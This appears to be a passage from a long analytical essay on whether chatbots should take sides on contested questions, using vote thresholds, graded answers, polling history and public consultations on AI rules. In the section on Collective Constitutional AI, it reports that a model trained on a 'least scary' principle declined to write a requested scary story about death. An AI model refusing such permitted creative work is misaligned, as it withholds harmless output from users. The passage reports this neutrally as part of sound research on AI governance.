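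Mill was writing about silencing, and a chatbot that recommends closing the city center to cars doesn't stop anyone from defending them. His argument supports a weaker rule, that the chatbot should explain the opponents' case fully and fairly whenever a user asks for it, even if only one resident agrees with it. The chatbot wouldn't have to include that case in every answer. Mill also thought some questions do get settled. He remarked that in mathematics all the argument is on one side, and he expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved. He worried that the benefits of debate would be lost along the way, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for it.

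If many people get their information from one system, then endorsing a view does come closer to silencing objections to it, because people can't ask to hear an objection they don't know exists. A chatbot could deal with this by mentioning, in one sentence, that serious objections exist and offering to explain them.

### Interracial marriage, 1958 to 2021

Polling on marriage between Black and White Americans shows how the different rules work when public opinion is badly wrong. Approval rose from 4% in 1958, when Gallup first asked, to 94% in 2021 (*U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%*, 2021). Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* (2011) shows disapproval exceeding approval until 1983 and approval first passing 50% in 1997.

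Suppose a couple asks a chatbot whether there is anything wrong with such a marriage. The table applies two of the fixed thresholds from earlier sections.

| Year | Approve | Simple majority | 80% of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 4% | Yes, it is wrong | Yes, it is wrong |
| 1968 | 20% | Yes, it is wrong | Alternatives |
| 1997 | 64% | No | Alternatives |
| 2007 | 77% | No | Alternatives |
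| 2011 | 86% | No | No |
| 2021 | 94% | No | No |

The 1968 entry in the last column is based on the assumption that at least some respondents had no opinion, which would bring disapproval below 80%. The 2007 entry depends on whether undecided respondents are counted. Gallup found 77% approval and 17% disapproval that year, so approval would have crossed the threshold, at 82%, if the developer had counted only decided answers. With all respondents counted, the chatbot would still have presented both sides of the question in 2007, 40 years after the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in *Loving v. Virginia*.

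A rule requiring two-thirds agreement in every group would have done better in 1968, when 17% of White adults and 56% of non-White adults approved. Neither side had two thirds of both groups, so the chatbot would have presented alternatives. For 1958, the result depends on who approved. If non-White adults were a tenth of the population and made up all of the 4% who approved, then 40% of them approved and at most 60% disapproved, so the chatbot would not have condemned the marriage. If approval was 4% in each group, it probably would have. The rule would also have been slow to accept the marriage. In 2002, only 44% of adults aged 50 and over approved, so a chatbot whose developer counted age groups would still have presented alternatives.

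A threshold that rises with the stakes has a similar drawback. At the 98% threshold used earlier for declining a feeding tube, the 4% who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would have been enough to keep the chatbot from condemning it, but the chatbot would also have presented alternative views in 2021. Excluding basic rights from the threshold gives a better result in both years, provided that the 1958 developer recognized interracial marriage as a basic right.

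The same proviso applies to the view that votes settle nothing. A chatbot following the epistemic criterion in 1958 would, in principle, have rejected the arguments against interracial marriage as bad and told the couple that nothing was wrong. But a developer of that time would have judged those arguments. If it had picked ten reviewers at random from the public, the chance that none of them approved of the marriage would have been about two in three (0.96^10 is 0.66), and the experts might have been little better.

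But reasons can change the result much sooner than votes can. The Supreme Court decided *Loving* in 1967, 16 years before approval overtook disapproval and 30 years before approval reached a majority. This is only weak evidence for trusting institutions that have to give reasons, because the same court had upheld an Alabama law in 1883 that punished interracial couples more severely than others. We also chose this example knowing the 2021 poll result, which nobody could have checked their answer against in 1958.

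### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Both companies publish rules for their chatbots. In the passages on contested questions, neither company uses vote share to decide whether a chatbot should take a side.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes an instruction to "assume an objective point of view." TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an earlier version, in which OpenAI asks the chatbot to give a fair account of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources" without adding an editorial line of its own. The test therefore depends partly on the sources and partly on which viewpoints are significant. A viewpoint could be significant because many people hold it, so the level of support may matter, but OpenAI sets no cut-off. OpenAI also gave an example in which the chatbot takes a side, answering yes to "Do Black lives matter?"

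OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still treats objectivity as a default that users can override only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI writes that its models often face questions with "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree." It gives this as a reason for having public rules at all, since intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs a model should make. As a threshold, it would require unanimity, and almost no moral question would ever be settled.

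OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats rights as limits on what people may do with the models. OpenAI commits to protecting privacy and preventing the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion." These commitments would rule out a tool for excluding interracial couples from housing, but they don't directly cover what a chatbot should answer when someone asks whether such couples should marry.

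Anthropic comes closer to the epistemic criterion. In a post on political even-handedness, the company lists character traits it has trained its model Claude on since early 2024. One is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree." This is almost Dearden's test, except that Claude judges what is reasonable.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules and says that by good values it doesn't mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values." It comes closest to a head count in a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, where Anthropic hopes that many people "across ethical traditions" would recognize Claude's conduct as sensible. That resembles the definition of a correct answer in Sorensen and colleagues' *Roadmap*, which requires an overwhelming majority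 across backgrounds. But "many" need not be an overwhelming majority, and Anthropic is describing Claude's conduct in general, so people might find an answer sensible even when they disagree with it.

The two tests can give different results. If most reliable sources support one side of a question and a few good arguments support the other, a chatbot that follows sources will lean toward the first side, and one that looks for reasonable disagreement will present both sides. Neither company gives a number that outsiders could use to check which questions its chatbot should treat as settled.

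### The reply from legitimacy

People disagree about what is reasonable as well as about what is right. Many Americans in 1958 would have called the case against interracial marriage reasonable, even obvious. A developer that declares one side of a dispute unreasonable is making a judgment that some of its users reject and that nobody elected it to make.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic doesn't address who has to approve changes to the constitution. Yuval Shany finds it unclear what sources Anthropic's more specific guidelines draw on, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI raises a similar concern about its own role, saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it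 would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level."

The philosopher Iason Gabriel gives the general version of this reply in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. He considers three ways to do this. Developers could look for principles that many moral traditions already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Or they could combine people's views through voting or a similar method. Only the last involves counting, so someone can agree with Gabriel about fairness without wanting a vote threshold.

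In education, Matthew Clayton and David Stevens raise a related objection to the epistemic criterion, arguing that a school policy and its justification must both be acceptable to politically reasonable people. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, defends the criterion against them. He thinks that if children are worse off not knowing that masks reduce the spread of a virus, that is a reason to teach it. Clayton and Stevens's standard also still requires a disputed judgment, because agreeing on which people are politically reasonable is no easier than agreeing on which positions are.

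Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, draws the stronger conclusion that a majority should decide. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that citizens disagree in good faith even about justice and rights, but still need to act together. Majority voting treats them as equals because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible while weighing everyone's equally. On this account, outvoted citizens have a reason to accept the law even though the vote hasn't shown that they were wrong.

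The 1958 poll seems to be strong evidence against this position, since the majority would have authorized a chatbot to condemn interracial couples. Waldron can reply that his argument in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) covers only societies with working democratic institutions and a general commitment to minority rights. The United States arguably didn't qualify in 1958, because many Southern states were keeping Black citizens from voting. But then somebody has to judge whether a society meets the conditions before its votes count, and that judgment can't itself rest on a vote.

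Waldron's argument also depends on the need for a common decision. The city has to either close its center or leave it open, so residents who disagree need a way to choose, and a majority vote is a fair one. A chatbot can report that the council voted for closure and explain the reasons on both sides without telling residents that the council was right. The majority's authority to close the streets therefore doesn't determine what the chatbot should say about whether closing them was wise.

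Waldron's argument has more force for opinion about the chatbot's conduct than for opinion about the issues themselves, because the developer needs a common decision about how the chatbot behaves by default. The public could vote, for example, that the chatbot should follow expert agreement on factual questions and present alternatives on questions of value. The epistemic criterion would then have a public mandate without anyone voting on vaccines or cars. OpenAI has done something somewhat similar by surveying people about model behavior.

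Such a vote wouldn't end the dispute, because someone would still have to apply the rule. Suppose 40% of the public holds a position that the developer concludes has no reasonable case. Defenders of the epistemic criterion would let the chatbot take a side, even if that means a private company dismisses all those people's view on its own judgment. Defenders of legitimacy would require the chatbot to present alternatives and accept that some users may come away believing something false and dangerous. Both can agree that the 40% is no evidence that the position is true, but they disagree about which mistake is worse. A person's answer will probably depend on whether they are thinking of vaccines or the city center.

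## Grading the answer by the split instead of using a threshold

So far the chatbot has had to either take a side or present alternatives. A developer could instead make its answer lean further toward the majority as the majority grows.

The main reason to grade the answer by the split is that a threshold makes the answer change abruptly. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 599 of the 1,000 residents support closing the city center to cars, the chatbot presents both sides. If two more residents change their minds, support is 60.1%, and the chatbot recommends closure without mentioning the 399 who disagree. Users now get a very different answer from last week's, though opinion has hardly moved. The threshold also gives a few votes too much influence. At 59.9%, a campaign can change the answer every user gets by winning over two residents, which it couldn't do at 62% even by winning over 150.

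A developer can make the answer switch back and forth less often by using two thresholds, as Community Notes does. The chatbot might start recommending closure at 62% and return to presenting alternatives below 58%. Each switch would still be as large as with a single threshold.

### Three graded designs

An answer can give each side space in proportion to its public support. In a 20-word answer, the two sides would get 12 and 8 words at a 60/40 split, 15 and 5 at 75/25, and 18 and 2 at 90/10.

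| Split | Answer |
|---|---|
| 60/40 | Closing the center would make streets quieter, cleaner and safer for children. It would also hurt shops that need deliveries. |
| 75/25 | Closing the center would make streets quieter, cleaner and safer for children and older people. It would also hurt shops. |
| 90/10 | Closing the center would make streets quieter, cleaner and safer for children and older people, and buses faster. Shops object. |

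Wikipedia has a similar rule, called due weight, but it weighs views by their prominence in reliable sources, not by how many members of the public hold them. The two measures can give very different results. If 30% of the public believed that vaccines cause autism, a chatbot that followed public opinion would give that claim 30% of its answer. In 1958, when about 4% of the public approved of interracial marriage, it would have given about 4% of its answer to defending it.

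**A stated majority view with dissent noted.** Here the chatbot reports what most people think and adds that others disagree:

- At 60/40: "Residents are divided. About 60% would close the center for quieter, safer streets, and 40% would keep it open for access to shops and homes."
- At 75/25: "Most residents, about three in four, would close the center for quieter, safer streets. The rest worry about access to shops and homes."
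- At 90/10: "Residents overwhelmingly support closing the center, for quieter, safer streets. About one in ten disagree, mainly over access."

Journalists call a similar practice weight-of-evidence reporting. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) quotes guidance from the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, and from the American radio network NPR. Both tell reporters to make clear when the evidence or scientific agreement favors one side.

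With this design, the answer is true even if the majority is wrong, because the chatbot reports opinion without endorsing it. But the answer may not be what the user wanted. A couple who asked in 1958 whether anything was wrong with their marriage would have been told that almost everyone disapproved, which they probably already knew.

In a **distributional response**, each user gets one side, and the share of answers on each side matches the split. For the table, we assume that each of the 1,000 residents asks once and that the chatbot has no information about them.

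| Split | Told "Yes, close it" | Told "No, keep it open" | Users who get their own view | Same, if the chatbot always takes the majority's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 600 | 400 | 52% | 60% |
| 75/25 | 750 | 250 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90/10 | 900 | 100 | 82% | 90% |

This removes the jump, since going from 599 supporters to 601 changes the answer for only two users. But at 90/10, one user in ten gets only the minority view, the other nine get only the majority view, and nobody sees the split.

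Most users who get the minority answer also disagree with it. Of the 100 users who hear "no," about 90 support closure. About 90 of the 100 opponents hear "yes." Anyone who asks twice has an 18% chance of getting contradictory answers.

### When a mixed answer is better than either extreme

The jump at a threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. In the model from the section on stakes, each dissenter loses L from a one-sided answer and every user loses h from a balanced one. The average loss is the same for both answers at the threshold, so switching between them there doesn't change it. Grading helps only if some answer in between has a lower average loss than both.

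Let d be the share of users who dissent, and let m be how much of the other side's case the chatbot includes, from 0 in a one-sided answer to 1 in a balanced one. Suppose each sentence about the other side helps dissenters by the same amount. The average cost is then

dL(1 − m) + hm.

This is a straight line in m, so its lowest point is always at 0 or 1, and a mixed answer never does better than both extremes. The best rule is therefore the original threshold of 1 − h/L, where the answer jumps from one extreme to the other.

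The result changes if the first sentence about the other side does more good than the fifth. That seems likely, because a user who knows that a serious objection exists can ask about it. As an illustration, suppose a dissenter's loss is L(1 − m)². The best value of m is then 1 − h/(2dL), or 0 if that is negative. With L at five times h, the fixed threshold would be 80%, and the graded rule gives:

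| Split | Share of the other side's case to include |
|---|---|
| 60/40 | 75% |
| 75/25 | 60% |
| 85/15 | 33% |
| 90/10 | 0% |

The chatbot still stops mentioning dissent at 90/10, but without a jump, because the minority's case has already shrunk to nothing by then. The squared loss is only a guess, but the table shows that the best amount of space for the minority need not be proportional to its size.

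### Views too rare to include

An Overton response includes every reasonable view, but the developer still needs to set a minimum level of support for including a view. A group of 1,000 residents will hold far more than two views about their city center. One resident may want to close it only on Sundays, and another may want to replace the streets with canals. A chatbot that included every view would produce an unreadable list.

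If each view gets space in proportion to its support, the length of the answer can create a threshold by accident. If stating a view takes at least ten words, a 100-word answer has no room for a view held by less than 10% of residents, and a 200-word answer has no room for one held by less than 5%. A user who asks for a short reply would see fewer views, for a reason unrelated to the merit of the views left out.

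Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had to choose a cut-off to measure how many views a model's answer covers. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions and uses judgments from 1,208 people in the United States. Each participant answered three questions, which gave about 60 participants per question. For each question, they wrote their own view, voted on what others had written, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight language models' answers represented them. The researchers grouped participants by their votes, using a method adapted from Polis, and treated each group as one view. An answer counts as covering a view if the group's average rating is at least 4, and the score is the fraction of views covered.

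The lower cut-off in this method is the minimum size of a group. The researchers tried minimums of one, three and five people, along with other settings, and for each question kept the combination that separated the groups best. A single person's opinion could therefore count as a view on one question but not on another.

This choice can largely determine the score. On gay conversion therapy, the method found 13 views, and the answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, for a score of 0.154. But 82% of the participants held those two views, while the remaining 18%, about 11 people, held the other 11, roughly one person per view. If the researchers had dropped every view held by only one person, the same answer would have covered all the remaining views and scored 1.

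Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted score, which counts each view by the number of people who hold it. The two scores can differ widely:

| Question and model | Views covered | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Gun control, o4-mini | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Climate policy, o4-mini | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
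| Climate policy, Gemma 3-27B | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

On climate policy, the unweighted score is the same whether an answer represents 80% of participants or 5%. The weighted score distinguishes the two but gives little reason to include minority views, since a one-sided answer to a 90/10 question already scores 0.9.

Across all 60 questions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to about 0.42 unweighted, and the weighted average was 0.48. A model that represented only the largest group on each question would have had a weighted score of 0.52, higher than all the tested models except DeepSeek V3, at 0.53. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers later tested three newer models on the 15 political questions, using an AI judge instead of human raters, and none beat o4-mini, the best of the original eight on those questions.

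To train a model to give Overton responses, a developer needs a list of views to reward. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, take theirs from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The researchers removed duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five. During training, an answer earns up to 1.5 points for covering the listed perspectives, up to 0.3 for keeping its own perspectives distinct, and up to 0.2 for its format.

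None of these points depend on how many people hold a view. OvertonBench requires a minimum number of people to hold a view, but this method only sets a minimum number of views, so a situation on which almost everyone agrees still gets five perspectives. A chatbot trained this way would learn to look for disagreement however opinion is split.

The training raised a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 21.0 to 47.2 on a 100-point measure of how fully an answer expresses the listed perspectives. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when Fu and colleagues explicitly asked it for several perspectives. When they removed the reward for distinct perspectives in a test on another small model, its answers kept getting longer, because a longer answer can cover more of the list.

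They also tested the models on an adapted version of OvertonBench, where the views come from real participants. Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when prompted for several perspectives and 0.428 after training, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441. This suggests that the machine-written lists overlap with what people think, though an AI model judged the answers. There is little other evidence to compare this with. Wu and Bodhwani's review found only four works that met its criteria for studying Overton responses against real human views, and all four used a whole population rather than separate countries or subgroups.

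### Whether stating the split corrects readers' impressions

The second design depends on readers taking in the percentages. Critics of journalism call coverage "false balance" when it treats two sides as equals but the evidence overwhelmingly favors one. Koehler tested whether opposing comments distort people's sense of agreement even when those people can see the exact percentages.

In three studies, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated each film's overall score. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were more divided over the other five. One group saw only the counts, while another also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how the researcher had chosen them.

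Participants who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film. The effect was modest in the first two studies, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations. It rose to 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so had to read it. The third study also asked how much the critics had agreed with one another. The group with opposing excerpts rated that agreement about one standard deviation lower than the group with counts alone.

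In a fourth study, 393 participants each read one statement about economics and the percentages of a panel of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel agreed strongly on a carbon tax, with 93% agreeing and 2% disagreeing, but split 38% to 36% on whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs. Some participants also read one comment from each side. When the panel strongly agreed, the comments made the experts seem more divided, and participants were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the panel was divided. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments didn't affect perceived agreement.

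The numbers therefore didn't fully correct the impression the comments gave. They may still have helped, but Koehler had no group that read the comments without the numbers, so his studies can't measure by how much. Other research suggests that such information helps. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes a study in which a statement about expert consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers.

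A chatbot that gives the 90/10 split and then one reason from each side is close to Koehler's setup, so some users will probably think the city is more divided than it is. Koehler suggests testing whether showing comments in proportion to each side's support reduces the distortion. If it does, that would favor the first design, at least in answers long enough to hold nine supporters' reasons and one opponent's.

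The experiments measured what people thought experts believed, not what those people came to believe themselves. Misjudging how much experts agree about vaccines can lead someone to refuse a vaccine. A user who thinks 75% of residents support closure when 90% do is wrong about the neighbors' views but can still judge the arguments.

### Splits among AI advisers

Users may also see a split when they put the same question to several AI systems. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often this would happen. They study questions that have a correct answer, not public opinion, but a developer faces a similar choice about whether to show dissent.

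They keep the jury theorem's assumptions and call dissent visible when each side has at least two advisers. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the user sees a split in about 61%. If the advisers are less than 80% accurate, a large enough panel will show a split more often than its majority is right. This happens with 14 or more advisers at 70% accuracy, and with six or more at 60%. The 80% is an adviser's accuracy, not a share of votes, so it doesn't support an 80% threshold for public opinion.

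A survey of 1,000 residents will nearly always include some opponents, so "some people disagree" would be true in almost every answer the chatbot gave. The size of the split is more informative than the existence of dissent. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before anyone sees the vote, but an 84.5% chance once the vote turns out to be 8 to 6. Sasahara and colleagues suspect that visible splits could lead users to trust a correct majority too little, but they haven't tested this on people.

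### Whether thresholds come back at every step

A defender of thresholds can reply that a graded design just adds more of them. The sample answers above need a rule for when "divided" becomes "most" and when "most" becomes "overwhelmingly." The developer also has to decide when the chatbot should stop mentioning dissent. If it stops when dissent falls below 5%, the design still has a threshold at 95% agreement, above which the chatbot takes the majority's side.

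The reply is right about that last step, and the developer should publish the cut-off like any other threshold. But the jump is much smaller. With an 80% threshold and balanced answers below it, the minority's space falls from half the answer to nothing. With proportional space and a 5% cut-off, it falls from 5% to nothing, so a badly chosen number does less harm. The steps in wording also matter less, because the chatbot can give the percentage, which changes gradually, alongside a word like "most."

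Mentioning dissent at every split would avoid the last cut-off, but then even Holocaust denial would get a mention.

Graded answers are also harder to check than answers that follow a published threshold. Under a proportional rule, users would have to count the words given to each side, and a developer could still fill a 19% minority's full share with the weakest arguments. Asking opponents whether the answer represents them, as OvertonBench does, is a better test, but it is expensive and has its own cut-off at a rating of 4. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered that cut-off as far as 3.6, the top three models stayed the same, though the full ranking changed somewhat.

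How neutral an answer seems isn't a reliable substitute for such a test, because a neutral-seeming answer may not cover the most views. Among seven models in both OvertonBench and a separate study of political slant, those that covered more views tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41, where higher slant scores mean the model seems more neutral), though seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

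Some decisions can't be graded to match the split in opinion. If a user asks for a one-word answer about the city center, the chatbot has to say yes, say no or decline to choose. Many rules about a chatbot's conduct are similar. When an adult asks for erotic fiction, for example, the chatbot either writes it or refuses. It could comply for a random 85% of adults and refuse the other 15%, but nobody on either side of the question would want that.

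## What public consultations on AI rules did with their vote shares

The public consultations described below mostly collected views on how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should give balanced information. None of them used a vote share to decide whether a chatbot may take a side on a particular question. The organizers still had to decide how much support a rule needed, and they did so in very different ways.

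### A cut-off from the length of Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles for choosing between possible responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, asked members of the public to write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the model trained on the public's constitution.

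A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam. Participants voted on each other's statements on Polis and had to cast 30 votes before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

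The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of those submitted, so moderation removed far more statements than the vote did.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic was already using, then accepted public statements from the top of the ranking until those also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

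Huang and colleagues had practical reasons for this. They expected their training method to work best on a constitution about as long as the existing one, and they wanted to compare models trained on the two constitutions. They write that the threshold had no "true" reference point.

With two groups, a score of 0.723 corresponds to about 85% agreement in each (0.85 × 0.85). A statement could also reach that score with 95% agreement in one group and 76% in the other, but not with less than 72% in either. These percentages include people who passed on the statement in the total.

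Small differences in support decided whether many statements passed. If the groups agree equally, a median score of 0.70 means just under 84% agreement in each group, so a statement in the middle of the ranking missed the cut-off by just over one percentage point per group. That statement might have passed with the same votes if Anthropic's own constitution had contained more ideas.

Taking the top 95 ideas also doesn't test for consensus. If participants had disagreed bitterly about everything, 95 ideas would still have entered the constitution, with lower scores. A third opinion group would tend to lower all the ideas' scores, but the cut-off would fall with them, which is an advantage over a fixed product threshold. A developer who adopted 0.723 as a general standard would lose that advantage and would in effect be basing the standard on the length of a 2023 document.

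The researchers considered keeping every statement and giving those with higher scores more weight in training, which would have applied a graded design to rules instead of answers. They chose the cut-off because it made the two constitutions easier to compare.

### What the cut-off removed

Some statements failed because few participants agreed with them. These included "AI should have emotion," "AI should be an ordained minister," and a statement that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

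Other statements failed because the two groups disagreed. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the 21 statements the researchers wrote to start the conversation. Neither entered the constitution and nothing replaced them, so the model had no instruction on how to weigh liberty against the common good, only a general principle about presenting all sides of a situation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left tradeoffs between principles to the model.

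When no view reaches the threshold, a chatbot can present the alternatives in its answer, but if a proposed rule falls short, the developer may leave it out, and the model then relies on its other training. A developer who wants balanced answers on disputed values therefore needs a separate rule requiring them. The public constitution had one only because statements calling for all sides to be presented passed the same cut-off.

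Before training, three researchers merged similar accepted statements, and the team reworded the resulting list as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Participants had voted only on the original statements.

One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. At least 72% of each group had agreed with the underlying statement, but participants may have been thinking of a menacing AI instead of a ghost story. Huang and colleagues note that people can agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. A high score for a short statement is therefore weak evidence that people support everything a model does because of it.

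### Ranking without a pass mark

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked participants to vote on the final wording of the rules. They worked within an OpenAI program on democratic input to AI and wrote three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. The process had five steps:

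1. On Remesh, 250 to 300 Americans learned about the issue, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers.
2. The researchers ranked the answers by minimum group agreement, and GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked ones into 30 to 40 draft clauses.
3. The facilitators who ran the process chose 7 to 15 of these clauses.
4. Experts suggested changes, and a new group of 250 to 300 people commented on the revised policy.
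5. About 1,000 other people voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

To help the facilitators choose, the software scored each draft clause. It took the answer that best supported the clause and multiplied the agreement rate in the least favorable group by a 0-to-1 rating of how strongly the answer justified the clause. In the researchers' example, 60% of the least favorable group agreed with the answer behind a clause about reputable medical sources, and the justification rating was 0.8, so the clause scored 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The facilitators had no numerical cut-off and looked for clauses that were diverse, coherent and well justified. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could harm the legitimacy of the process.

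The final votes came out as follows:

| Policy | Overall support | Lowest demographic group | Least popular clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | 63% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | 76% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | 64% |

On vaccines, Republicans were the least favorable group, at 72%, compared with 87% for Democrats. On medical advice, four groups tied at 70%: women, Black participants, people without a religion, and people with no more than a high school education.

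The groups covered age, gender, religion, race, education and political party, and each had at least 100 members, so smaller groups don't appear separately. Hispanic Americans made up about 7% of the participants, compared with 19% of the population, and the results by race list only White, Black and other participants. The 70% minimum therefore doesn't show whether 70% of Hispanic participants supported the policy.

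The last vote measured support but had no pass mark, so the clause with 63% support stayed in the medical policy. It told the assistant not to give a diagnosis or treatment advice in response to general medical questions, and to offer research from trusted sources instead. A two-thirds rule would have kept 8 of the policy's 11 clauses, and an 80% rule would have kept only 2.

A strict rule would also have removed some of the experts' contribution. After a doctor pointed out that some kinds of evidence are better than others, the researchers added a clause that ranks sources from medical society guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions, and it got 64%. Someone who thinks experts should settle factual questions has a good reason to keep the clause regardless of its vote share.

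Support for a whole policy is also weak evidence of support for each of its clauses. Three in four participants supported the medical policy, but some may have done so because they liked most of it. A developer who reported only the 75% would hide that more than a third didn't support one of its clauses.

### Rival instructions at 55%

Konya and colleagues show a page of results from the vaccine consultation, which asked how an AI should respond to requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus or the subject is widely debated. The page lists eleven answers, each with 55% agreement among 273 participants. Five are summarized below, with the lowest agreement each received in any of the seven age, religion and gender groups on the page.

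| What the AI should do | Overall agreement | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|
| Rely heavily on sources like the CDC and WHO | 55% | 49% |
| Give only information from the American Medical Association | 55% | 46% |
| State only well-known facts from both sides | 55% | 51% |
| Describe the debate and the arguments on each side | 55% | 51% |
| Avoid the topic and leave it to professionals | 55% | 51% |

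An AI can't both describe the arguments and avoid the topic, but at least 10% of participants agreed with both instructions, since the two shares add up to 110%. A simple majority rule would accept all five instructions, and a two-thirds rule would reject them all. Ranking the instructions by minimum group agreement doesn't help much either, because three of them tie at 51%.

Remesh can also ask participants which of two answers they prefer, and that would have forced a choice here. The researchers ranked answers by agreement because they were looking for common ground. They acknowledge that their process doesn't directly handle issues that lack consensus but still need a decision.

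In the last vote, 64% supported the final policy's clause telling the assistant to give a range of evidence, without claiming a definitive answer, when there is no medical consensus. The other 36% may have wanted the AI to avoid the topic, follow the CDC or do something else, and a developer who wanted to satisfy more people would need to know which.

### Agreement with a model's reading of the rules

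OpenAI didn't ask people to vote on rules in its largest published consultation. It had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people by the time it released the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a study of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States.

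Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right response is a matter of judgment. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers using the Model Spec. OpenAI calls this system the Model Spec Ranker. On average, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

That 80% is an average rate of agreement with the ranker, not the share of people who support the Model Spec or any rule in it. The same average could come from 1,000 people who each agreed with the ranker four times out of five, or from 800 who always agreed and 200 who never did, in which case a fifth of the public would reject everything. If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing two answers at a time, a ranker that ordered the answers at random would score about 50%.

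The figure also depends on how the ranker interprets the Spec. OpenAI warns that another model might interpret it differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected its rankings. That training could make the rules look closer to public opinion than they are. If the Spec says little about a prompt, the ranker may rely on what people usually like, and participants will then tend to agree with it.

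Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps mostly involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to look for rule changes that would close the largest gaps. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

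OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing public preferences against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. It set no level of support at which it had to accept a proposal. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, especially at the platform level, the highest. This gives the most important rules the most protection, as a threshold that rises with the stakes would. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

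### Popular proposals that OpenAI rejected

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of OpenAI's post, lists one adopted change and two proposals that OpenAI turned down or deferred. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists the same outcomes. Both draw on OpenAI's post, so they aren't independent confirmation, and neither includes the percentage of participants who supported each proposal.

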